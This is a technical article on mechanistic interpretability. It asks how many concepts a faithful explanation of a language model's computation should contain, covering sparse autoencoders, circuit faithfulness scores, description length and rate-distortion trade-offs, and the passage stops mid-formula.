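# How many concepts a faithful explanation of a model's computation should contain

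## What does it mean to count the concepts in an explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a trained model while it processes an input, work out which ones mattered for the result, and describe what they stand for. The resulting explanation consists of some of the model's internal features, some connections between them, and usually a short English label for each feature. An explanation with more parts takes longer to read, but one with too few may be inaccurate because it leaves out steps the output depended on.

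### Activations, and why single neurons mix meanings

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of typically a few hundred to several thousand numbers. Two kinds of component change the activations. Attention heads mostly move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. Each component adds its output to a running total, so the activation at a late layer is the sum of all earlier components' outputs.

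Single numbers, or neurons, are the obvious candidates for the parts of an explanation, but many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A researcher could label a neuron "blue" if it rose whenever the text mentioned the colour blue and stayed near zero otherwise. Some neurons do behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks trained on artificial data.

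On the usual account, called superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons that have to represent red, green and blue. Red gets the direction $(1, 0)$, and green and blue get the directions 120 degrees to either side of it, so the three are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron then responds to all three colours, with an activation of 1 for full red and −0.5 for full green or full blue. However, different colours can now produce the same activations. A dark red (one third of full red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue) both land on $(1/3, 0)$.

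The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours may be active at once, but this limit excludes salmon and white from the palette, because both need all three. So this toy example already has a budget for active features, which makes the code readable but rules out the colours that combine the most features.

For the general case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. It is less certain that large language models work this way than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can mix meanings even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

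### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use a version with three steps. Call the activation $x$ and the number of features in the dictionary $D$. The encoder computes one score for each feature:

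$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

The selection step, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(a)$$

The decoder multiplies each surviving score by the direction of its feature and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to minimize the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. No one specifies the features in advance. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with $k$ from 32 to 512, and their largest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million features.

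Researchers assume that a sum of a few dozen features can be enough, even when the dictionary holds millions, because a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The SAE supplies only directions and scores, so researchers look for a feature's meaning by collecting texts on which it scores high and texts on which it scores low, then asking a language model what the high-scoring ones share. Early SAEs on a small model yielded features with labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". A feature, or a small group of features, counts as a concept once a person can attach such a meaning to it, which is not possible for every feature.

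The sum is also never quite exact. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) writes the activation as the sum of features, an offset and an error term. In their SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. The model still uses whatever is in the error term, even if an explanation omits it.

### Circuits and how to test them

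A list of active features describes what a model represents at one point, but not which of those features the model used or what it used them for. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out some behaviour. The nodes can be attention heads and MLPs, individual neurons, or SAE features. The edges show where the output of one node feeds into another. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and look for circuits containing 1 to 2% of them.

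Their test of a proposed circuit needs two prompts. Take "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict a plural verb such as "are". The contrasting, or "corrupted", prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it again on the clean prompt. Along every edge outside the circuit, substitute the stored value from the corrupted run. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever the current run produces.
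3. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the plural verb.

If the circuit contains everything that matters for the choice, the preference should survive, although some 98% of the edges now carry information about a single key. Researchers call this kind of replacement ablation. To put the result on a common scale, Hanna and colleagues compare it with the two unmodified runs:

$$F = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

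Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs, and the model scores 0.60 on the clean prompt and −0.50 on the corrupted one. With only the circuit intact, it scores 0.45. Then $F = (0.45 + 0.50)/(0.60 + 0.50) = 0.95/1.10 \approx 0.86$. The circuit recovers 86% of the difference between the two prompts, just above the 85% that Hanna and colleagues aim for. An $F$ of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and an $F$ of 1 means it matches the whole model.

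Barez and colleagues warn that $F$ can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not a percentage of the computation explained. A circuit that scored 0.80 in the example would get $F \approx 1.18$, which can happen if the edges left out were pushing against the right answer. When $F$ is averaged, a high value on one prompt can hide a low value on another. A circuit with an $F$ of 1.18 on one prompt and 0.54 on another has the same mean as a circuit with 0.86 on both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists such hidden failures on single inputs among the known weaknesses of circuit evaluation.

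The score also depends on the replacement values. Some researchers use each component's average value over a dataset, as Marks and colleagues do, or zero, instead of values from a contrasting prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the method often change circuits' scores significantly. The contrasting prompt also largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the contrast had been "The doors on the cabinet", the corrupted run would also have predicted "are". The test would then not have measured how the model distinguishes singular from plural, and the denominator of $F$ would have been close to zero.

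### Four quantities called "size"

Suppose someone reports that explanation A is smaller than explanation B. That could refer to any of the following:

- the number of features active on one input, written L0 (with TopK, L0 is simply $k$);
- the dictionary size $D$, the number of features the SAE can choose from;
- the number of edges in a circuit (or of nodes, in some papers);
- the description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the explanation to someone who will rebuild what it explains.

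These differ even in very simple cases. Suppose a model processes pictures of a single coloured shape, with ten colours and ten shapes, all combinations equally common. One SAE has a feature for each colour and a feature for each shape. Another has a feature for each combination, so "red circle" and "red square" are separate features with nothing in common. Suppose also that a later part of the model outputs whether the shape is red, and a circuit has to account for that output on all hundred pictures.

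| | Separate colour and shape features | One feature per coloured shape |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per picture (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Dictionary size ($D$) | 20 | 100 |
| Edges into the "red" report | 1 | 10 |
| Bits to name the active features | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The second SAE has half the L0 of the first, but its dictionary is five times as large and its circuit ten times as large. Picking out one picture takes the same number of bits with either SAE, because there are a hundred possibilities in both cases ($\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$). The second SAE is simpler by L0, the count most papers report. But most people would say the first is the better explanation, because it shows that red circles and red squares have something in common.

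Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by holding a separate entry for each one, but would be completely uninteresting. A low L0 is therefore informative only when the dictionary size is also given.

L0 also refers to a single activation, meaning one token at one layer. With $k = 32$, a ten-token prompt and a twelve-layer model, the SAEs produce $32 \times 10 \times 12 = 3{,}840$ active features. A circuit keeps some of these, and its size is the number a reader of the explanation will notice.

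Another problem with circuit sizes is that the count depends on the unit. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance when the nodes were SAE features and error terms. When the nodes were neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. They add that the comparison is not entirely fair, since one error term can carry far more information than one neuron. For a while the difference looked like good evidence that neurons are the wrong unit.

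In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and made two changes. They studied the neurons inside the MLP, where each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, rather than the MLP's outputs. This change alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also used a better method of estimating which neurons matter. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, similar to SAE features in the same model. Much of the gap between neurons and SAE features therefore came from which numbers the earlier work counted as neurons and how it ranked them.

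Counting edges also requires a convention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the one in MIB, where a node counts as all of its outgoing edges and a single neuron counts as the corresponding fraction of them. "Circuit size" may therefore refer to different counts in different papers.

### Matching the output and matching the steps

The score $F$ depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose a model answers "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" by adding the tens, adding the units and combining the results. One explanation describes those steps, and another describes a table containing the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. Both give 38, and both give the right answer for every other pair, so comparing outputs can't show that only the first describes what the model did.

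*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, a much stronger requirement, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer over a stated range of inputs.

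A circuit has an advantage over the table of sums, because its nodes and edges are parts of the model. But a good $F$ still doesn't show that they are the right parts. Two circuits, even ones with little overlap, could both pass the test on the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. And *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that choosing between circuits by $F$ can lead to the wrong choice. The study ran each of several discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. In some of these comparisons, the circuit with the better $F$ did worse on held-out prompts.

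The smallest set of parts that preserves an output may be smaller than the set the model used, for example when the model reaches the same answer by two routes and the smallest set contains only one of them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing a minimum level of faithfulness first, then looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it. On that approach, the number of concepts depends on which kind of faithfulness is chosen and what level is required.

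### Fixed and adaptive budgets

The selection step can use either a fixed or an adaptive budget. TopK uses a fixed budget, which gives every activation the same number of features. If $k = 32$, a comma gets 32 features and so does the last word of a difficult question. An adaptive budget lets the number differ from input to input. BatchTopK, a variant that Barez and colleagues describe, pools the scores from a batch of $B$ inputs and keeps the $Bk$ largest, regardless of which input they come from. With two inputs and $k = 32$, it keeps 64 scores in total, so one input might get 12 features and the other 52. After training, a single threshold for all features replaces the pooling, so that the result for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

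Researchers face a similar choice with circuits. They can look for one circuit that covers a whole task, or draw a new graph, called an attribution graph, for each prompt. The size of these graphs may vary from prompt to prompt.

A faithful explanation could contain the same number of concepts for every input, or the number could grow with how much there is in the input to represent. A fixed number makes explanations easy to compare, and readers know in advance how much they will have to read. But a comma seems to contain less to represent than the last word of a difficult question, so a rule that gives both of them 32 features will probably include unnecessary features for the comma or leave out necessary ones for the word.

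## How can the length of an explanation be measured in bits?

Description length puts the number of active features, the size of the dictionary and the precision of the feature strengths on a single scale. Preferring the explanation with the shortest description is an idea from statistics called minimum description length (MDL).

### Two-part codes

The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. In its usual form, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) reviews, a sender wants to transmit data $X$ to a receiver. The sender first transmits a model $M$ of the regularities in the data, then whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the data:

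$$L(X) = L(M) + L(X \mid M)$$

The best model has the smallest total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the second term as $-\log_2 P(X \mid M)$, because an efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$.

Take a weather record of 1,000 days, 100 of them rainy. At one bit per day, the record takes 1,000 bits. A sender could instead start with the number of rainy days, which takes 10 bits, and then use a code designed for 10% rain. This code spends 3.3 bits on each rainy day and 0.15 on each dry one, or 469 bits altogether, so the total is 479. The average of 0.469 bits per day is the entropy of the record:

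$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The sender could also use a "model" that lists the dates of all the rainy days. The second part is then empty, but the list takes about 1,000 bits. MDL therefore rejects this model, which memorizes the data, without a separate rule against memorizing.

### An SAE as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed treating an SAE as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a list of active features and their strengths for each activation. The receiver adds up the corresponding directions. An exact code would also include the leftover error, but Ayonrinde and colleagues require only that the error stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They measure it either on the activations or on the model's predictions when it runs on the reconstructions.

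Naming one feature out of a dictionary of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes $B$ bits. With L0 active features, the list therefore needs at most

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The decoder doesn't appear in this formula. Its cost is the same however many activations follow, so Ayonrinde and colleagues treat it as negligible for a large dataset.

Their main example is an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with L0 = 65 and $D$ = 25,000. They set $B$ = 7, meaning 8-bit numbers without the sign, since the strengths are never negative. The result is

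$$65 \times (7 + 14.61) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token.}$$

About two thirds of these bits identify which features are active. Doubling the dictionary would add one bit per active feature, or 65 bits in total, which is as many as it takes to describe three active features. A dictionary of 50,000 would therefore give a shorter explanation only if it reduced L0 to 62 or less at the same error.

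The formula is a fairly loose upper bound. It includes bits for the order of the features, although the order doesn't affect their sum, and leaving it out would shorten the description by about 300 bits. If the number of active features varies from token to token, the sender also has to specify that number. This takes only 9 bits for any number from 1 to 512, so letting the number vary adds very little to the length by itself.

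### Checking the GPT-2 comparison

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the SAE with two extremes. The first sends GPT-2's activation unencoded, as 768 numbers at 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits. The second uses a dictionary with one entry for every possible context, so L0 = 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so $D = 50{,}257^{128}$ and $\log_2 D \approx 1{,}999$.

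The paper gives 13,993 bits per token for the giant dictionary, which is 7 × 1,999. But the formula adds the bits for the strength to the bits for the name, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. With this figure, the SAE explanation is still the shortest of the three, but the giant dictionary's is about 1.4 times as long rather than ten times, and it is now shorter than the raw activations instead of longer.

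The SAE's advantage over the raw activations is also doubtful. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while 5,376 bits give almost exact activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair. If a 7% error is acceptable, the raw numbers can be rounded much more coarsely. The rate-distortion function (the fewest bits that suffice for a given error) comes to about 1,470 bits for 768 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, and no other activations with the same total variance need more. Practical codes only approach this limit, but at equal error the SAE may still have little or no advantage in length.

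### Paying for the dictionary

A lookup table can also be much smaller than a dictionary for every possible context, because it only needs entries for the activations in the dataset. If the dataset has a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits and giving its strength takes another 7, for a total of 37. The table therefore scores almost 40 times better than the SAE on bits per token, even though it explains nothing.

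The table loses only if the sender has to pay for the dictionary. A simple way to price a model, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) mentions, is to multiply its number of parameters by the bits per parameter. At 7 bits per number, each dictionary entry costs 5,376 bits. The SAE's 25,000 entries then cost 134 million bits, which it earns back after about 34,000 tokens if the alternative is to send raw activations. For a billion tokens, the costs are as follows:

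| Code | List, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One entry per token in the dataset | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |
| One entry per possible context | 2,006 | over $10^{590}$ | over $10^{590}$ |

Ayonrinde and colleagues are right that the SAE's dictionary adds almost no bits per token. But the table's dictionary grows with the dataset, so we can't rule the table out with a calculation that leaves out dictionaries. The table would also do badly if we measured its error on new text, because it has no entries for contexts it hasn't stored.

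In prequential coding, an alternative that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes, the sender never transmits the model, so the message length depends on the learning algorithm instead of on the bits assigned to parameters. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses a training objective that penalizes every dictionary entry in use, the strengths, and the leftover error. Each penalty can be read as the length of one part of a message.

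### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

The GPT-2 figures are arithmetic on a single existing SAE. To find out what kind of features the shortest code would contain, Ayonrinde and colleagues ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their procedure was:

1. Fix a tolerance for the error, in this case a mean squared error of 0.0150.
2. Train SAEs with different combinations of $D$ and L0 that all reach it.
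3. Round the feature strengths as coarsely as possible without raising the error much. About 5 bits per strength were enough.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths over the dataset, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

With small dictionaries and many active features, the features were fragments of digits, and the code's length grew in proportion to L0 because most of the bits encoded feature strengths. With very large dictionaries and few active features, the features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. L0 was low, but the code was long because identifying each active feature in such a large dictionary took more bits. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest code, and their features were strokes long enough to be recognizable and general enough to appear in several digits.

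This result is encouraging, since most people would probably also describe handwriting in strokes, but it's a small one. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at a sample of them, and the data were images, not the activations of a language model. The result may also depend on how much error the researcher is willing to accept. In the discussion of the longer forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, a reader asked whether one SAE could be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected so, at least with the same bit rate for every input, but they hadn't tested it rigorously. If they are right, the best number of features changes with the accepted error.

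### When should a feature split?

SAEs with larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Sometimes the split adds a real distinction, as when a feature for mathematical terminology is replaced by separate features for quantifiers and category theory. Other splits seem pointless. One SAE, for example, learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. We can't tell the two cases apart from a low L0, but Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that we sometimes can from description length.

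Their example has two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. A plain dictionary has one feature for A and one for B, and both are active when the concepts occur together. A split dictionary has three features, for A without B, B without A, and A and B together, of which at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation equally well. If $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$ are the probabilities of A, of B and of both together, then

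$$L_0^{\text{plain}} = p_A + p_B, \qquad L_0^{\text{split}} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}.$$

Splitting therefore lowers L0 whenever A and B ever coincide. The lengths are

$$L^{\text{plain}} = H(p_A) + H(p_B),$$

$$L^{\text{split}} = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}).$$

Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of inputs:

| | L0, plain | L0, split | Bits, plain | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
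| Independent (together in 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Strongly correlated (together in 8%) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If A and B are independent, adding a third feature for their combination lengthens the code, even though it lowers L0. The two codes are equally long when A and B occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of roughly 0.16. Above that rate, the third feature shortens the code.

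Dictionary size can also change the answer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) imagines someone who has to describe everyday scenes with a limited vocabulary and a maximum number of words per scene. If the vocabulary is very small, a combined word such as "sidewalktree" may be worth having. According to the theory, larger dictionaries recover more of the basic features, starting with the most common ones. A merged feature may therefore mean that the dictionary is too small, whereas people usually worry that splitting means it's too large.

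Description length doesn't always agree with intuition, though. The previous section compared two dictionaries for pictures with one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. If the code treats each feature separately, as in the A and B example, the dictionary with ten colours and ten shapes needs $20 \times H(0.1) \approx 9.4$ bits per picture. The dictionary with a feature for each of the hundred combinations needs only $100 \times H(0.01) \approx 8.1$, even though it doesn't show what red circles and red squares have in common. Including the length of the dictionary reverses the result only when there are few pictures. At 5,376 bits per entry, the 80 extra entries add 430,000 bits, and the shorter lists make up for that after about 330,000 pictures.

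Both codes are longer than necessary here because neither uses the fact that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that did would need 6.6 bits with either dictionary. Similarly, encoding A and B as a pair would give the two dictionaries equal lengths. So the description lengths in these examples differ between dictionaries only because the code encodes each feature separately.

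### Understanding features one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for coding features separately. A person who reads an explanation should be able to understand each feature without checking which others are active. They call this condition independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of feature activations $z$ and $e(z_i)$ is the explanation of one of them, then

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

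In English, "adding" explanations can be as simple as putting words next to each other, as in "the big blue bouncy ball". Without the condition, a reader might have to learn what features mean in combination, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs. The condition also implies that the length of an explanation is the sum of the lengths for its features, as the calculations above assume.

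An SAE's decoder meets the condition because each active feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Features arranged in a hierarchy, where "bird" can be active only if "animal" is, also meet it. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude general nonlinear decoders, in which the effect of one number may depend on all the others, even though such decoders could compress the activations further.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports a learned code that transmits GPT-2's activations in 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 uncompressed, while the model predicts text as well as before. That's around a ninth of the SAE's 1,405 bits, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the learned code's accuracy is measured on predictions and the SAE's on activations. The learned code is designed to save bandwidth, so its numbers don't need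 to mean anything to a person. Judging explanations by length alone would strongly favor codes like this, even if nobody could interpret them.

The condition may also be weaker than it sounds. A linear decoder guarantees that the features add up in the reconstructed activation, but the model's later layers are nonlinear, so a feature's effect on the output can still depend on which other features are active.

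Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into the bits that describe the parts and their connections, and the bits that relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. Compressing the model helps only if it removes more bits of the first kind than it adds of the second. Researchers can compute the number of the first kind fairly easily, but the number of the second depends on the reader, and Gauderis and colleagues point out that less work has gone into reducing it.

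Even with a linear decoder, a shorter code can have less meaningful features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, also imagine a sender and a receiver, but they measure length by average L0 and assume that both sides already have the dictionary. In their toy model, concepts are directions of equal strength at right angles to one another. If each feature stands for exactly one concept, then

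$$L_0 + \text{error} = \text{average number of concepts present}.$$

With five concepts present on average and an L0 of three, the error is two. An SAE that bundles concepts that often occur together may achieve a lower error with the same L0, and an SAE with one concept per feature can then match it only by using more features. The equation relies on simplifying assumptions, so real activations won't follow it exactly. Even without those assumptions, requiring features to stick more strictly to single concepts can never reduce the L0 needed for a given error, and may raise it.

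### What if the errors aren't equal?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make the practical objection in *Sparse but Wrong* that the method can't choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. If a researcher trains SAEs with 32,768 features each and L0 of 20, 50, 100 and 200, their errors will differ, and perhaps only one will be close to the tolerance, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

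$D$ and L0 could be chosen together, as in the MNIST experiment, but this requires training many SAEs, which Ayonrinde and colleagues list as a limitation. The researcher must still choose the tolerance, and a stricter tolerance generally requires more features. A full two-part code would also count the bits needed to describe the leftover error, but someone would have to decide how precisely to record the activations.

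Two explanations with equal error may not be equally faithful either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same L0 and the same squared error, yet preserve different information for a linear readout, meaning a simple predictor fitted to the activations. Deshpande also trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, adding a training term to one of each pair to protect such readouts. The extra term reduced the distortion of the readouts by 10.6 to 11.4% while the reconstruction error hardly changed. However, the SAEs trained with it did worse on a test of whether GPT-2 could still identify the indirect object of a sentence. If the tolerance refers only to squared error, MDL may therefore be comparing explanations that preserve different information.

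### From activations to weights

There seem to be few uses of MDL on language models since 2025, and the most developed one describes a model's weights rather than choosing between SAEs. Sharkey, who co-wrote the SAE proposal, has worked with others on describing weights instead of activations, and discusses this work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For any given token, the method tries to keep as few pieces as possible while preserving the model's output.

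A mechanism may consist of several pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues use MDL to group them. With $k$ groups, each use of a group costs

$$\log_2 k + \alpha r$$

bits, where $r$ is the number of pieces in the group and $\alpha$ sets the price per piece. This is close to the formula for SAEs, with $\alpha r$ in place of $B$. It also omits the one-time cost of the dictionary. Two equally common pieces belong together if they are active at the same time often enough, much as A and B deserved a joint feature if their correlation was high enough. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 1$, it would be worth merging two pieces if one were active in more than about 13% of the cases where the other was. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because the individual pieces were usually interpretable already.

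The paper also discusses a version of the lookup table in which every input gets its own made-up piece of the weights that produces the right output. It guards against this by requiring that unused pieces can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output, rather than by counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Made-up pieces would fail this test. The real decomposition passes it only partly, since a search for harmful combinations changed the output moderately after about 20 steps and drastically after 320.

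Bushnaq and colleagues want to measure the length of a description of the computation that turns an input into an output, but they say they aren't doing so yet. SAEs give short descriptions of activations, and their own method gives short descriptions of the weights in use, but neither gives a short description of that computation. They regard the length of the weights' description as a proxy, and say that finding a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is remains an open problem.

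## When does theory favour a budget that varies with the input?

The best number of features depends on how much error a researcher accepts, and some inputs need more features than others to reach the same error. The rate-distortion function is information theory's standard tool for this trade-off.

### The fewest bits for a given error

Claude Shannon introduced the rate-distortion function for a sender who may garble a message slightly in order to save bits. Mencattini and colleagues start from his definition, which in the notation used here is

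$$R(\varepsilon) = \inf_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\,\varepsilon} I(x;\hat{x}).$$

Here $x$ is the message, $\hat{x}$ is the receiver's version of it, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that $\hat{x}$ carries about $x$. The formula gives the smallest $I$ among all ways of turning $x$ into $\hat{x}$ whose average error stays within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

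For example, an exact record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits. If the receiver may get 10% of the flips wrong, the rate-distortion function is $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.531$ bits per flip, so about 531 bits are enough.

The bits and the error are both averages, so a sender may spend more bits on one message than on another. Suppose a model produces two kinds of activation equally often, each made of 100 independent Gaussian numbers. The numbers have variance 1 in the easy kind and 16 in the hard kind. With $r$ bits per number, the lowest possible error per number is the variance times $2^{-2r}$. A sender with 100 bits per activation on average could divide them in these two ways:

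| | Bits, easy | Bits, hard | Error, easy | Error, hard | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length for both | 100 | 100 | 25 | 400 | 212.5 |
| Best division | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best division gives the easy activations no bits. Their error rises from 25 to 100, but the average error falls by more than half. The sender needs only one extra bit per activation to indicate which kind it is.

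Shannon's function describes a source of messages. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, define a version for a single string of bits, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs something within the tolerance. (An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it exactly.) A string of 1,000 zeros has a very short program at any tolerance, whereas a typical record of 1,000 coin flips needs a program of about 531 bits when 10% of the flips may be wrong.

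Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves of individual strings can have roughly any shape, within some basic constraints. But they also cite earlier results showing that a string of independent draws from one source very probably has a curve close to Shannon's. So a fixed length is nearly optimal for long messages of this kind, because almost all of them need the same number of bits. It is a poor choice for a mixture of easy and hard messages like the one in the table.

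No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi used ordinary compression software to estimate it and drew approximate rate-distortion curves for single objects of several types. The search was slow, but it shows that the idea of a separate curve for each input isn't purely theoretical.

### The shortest explanation within a set error

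Gauderis and colleagues treat explanation as constrained optimization, with a strict limit on the error, instead of minimizing the sum of the two parts of an MDL code. They reason that people normally use MDL on data with an unknown amount of noise, whereas researchers have a trained network's weights and can compute every activation exactly. Any error left in the explanation is therefore error the researcher chose to accept.

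Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to every component that the explanation covers, not only to the final output. A reader must therefore be able to rebuild each component's behaviour from its description. Otherwise, someone could describe a component as "a mathematical function", which would be true but useless.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, expresses the trade-off as a pair of functions. An explanation here is any function $g$ that approximates the outputs of the model $f$, and its complexity $K(g)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. One function gives the least error at a given complexity, and the other gives the least complexity at a given error:

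$$\text{err}_f(n) = \min_{K(g)\le n} \text{error}(f,g), \qquad \text{len}_f(\varepsilon) = \min\{K(g) : \text{error}(f,g)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Rao proves that they contain the same information:

$$\text{err}_f(n)\le\varepsilon \iff n\ge\text{len}_f(\varepsilon).$$

Suppose each input has its own pair of functions. Then, almost by definition, if every explanation has the same length, the error will differ between inputs, and if every explanation has the same error, the length will differ. Both can be constant only if the same length happens to give the same error on every input.

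Rao also shows that an explanation with no error needs as many bits as the shortest program for the model itself. This is correct if "error" means the worst error on any input. Rao extends the result to average error, but it can fail in that case. A model might output zero on every input in the dataset and something very complicated on all other inputs. "Always zero" is then a very short explanation with an average error of zero.

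Another of Rao's theorems connects these functions to rate-distortion theory:

$$\text{len}_f(\varepsilon)\ge R_f(\varepsilon) - \text{constant}.$$

Rao defines $R_f(\varepsilon)$ as the fewest bits that represent the model within error $\varepsilon$. This adds very little to $\text{len}_f(\varepsilon)$, which already means nearly the same thing. Shannon's function couldn't simply replace $R_f$, because it applies to a random source and a trained model is one fixed object.

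### Do local explanations need fewer bits?

A local explanation only has to be accurate near one particular input. Rao shows that with the same number of bits, the average error of the best local explanations is no larger than the error of the best global one, because the best global explanation is available in every neighbourhood and a local explanation can always match it. The proof uses worst-case error throughout. It wouldn't work if the global error were an average, because the worst error in one neighbourhood can be larger than the average over all inputs.

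This result allows local explanations to be simpler but doesn't say by how much. Rao's estimate of the difference is for models whose output changes by at most $L$ when the input moves by one unit. If inputs have $d$ dimensions, a global explanation needs at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}\log\frac{L}{\varepsilon}$$

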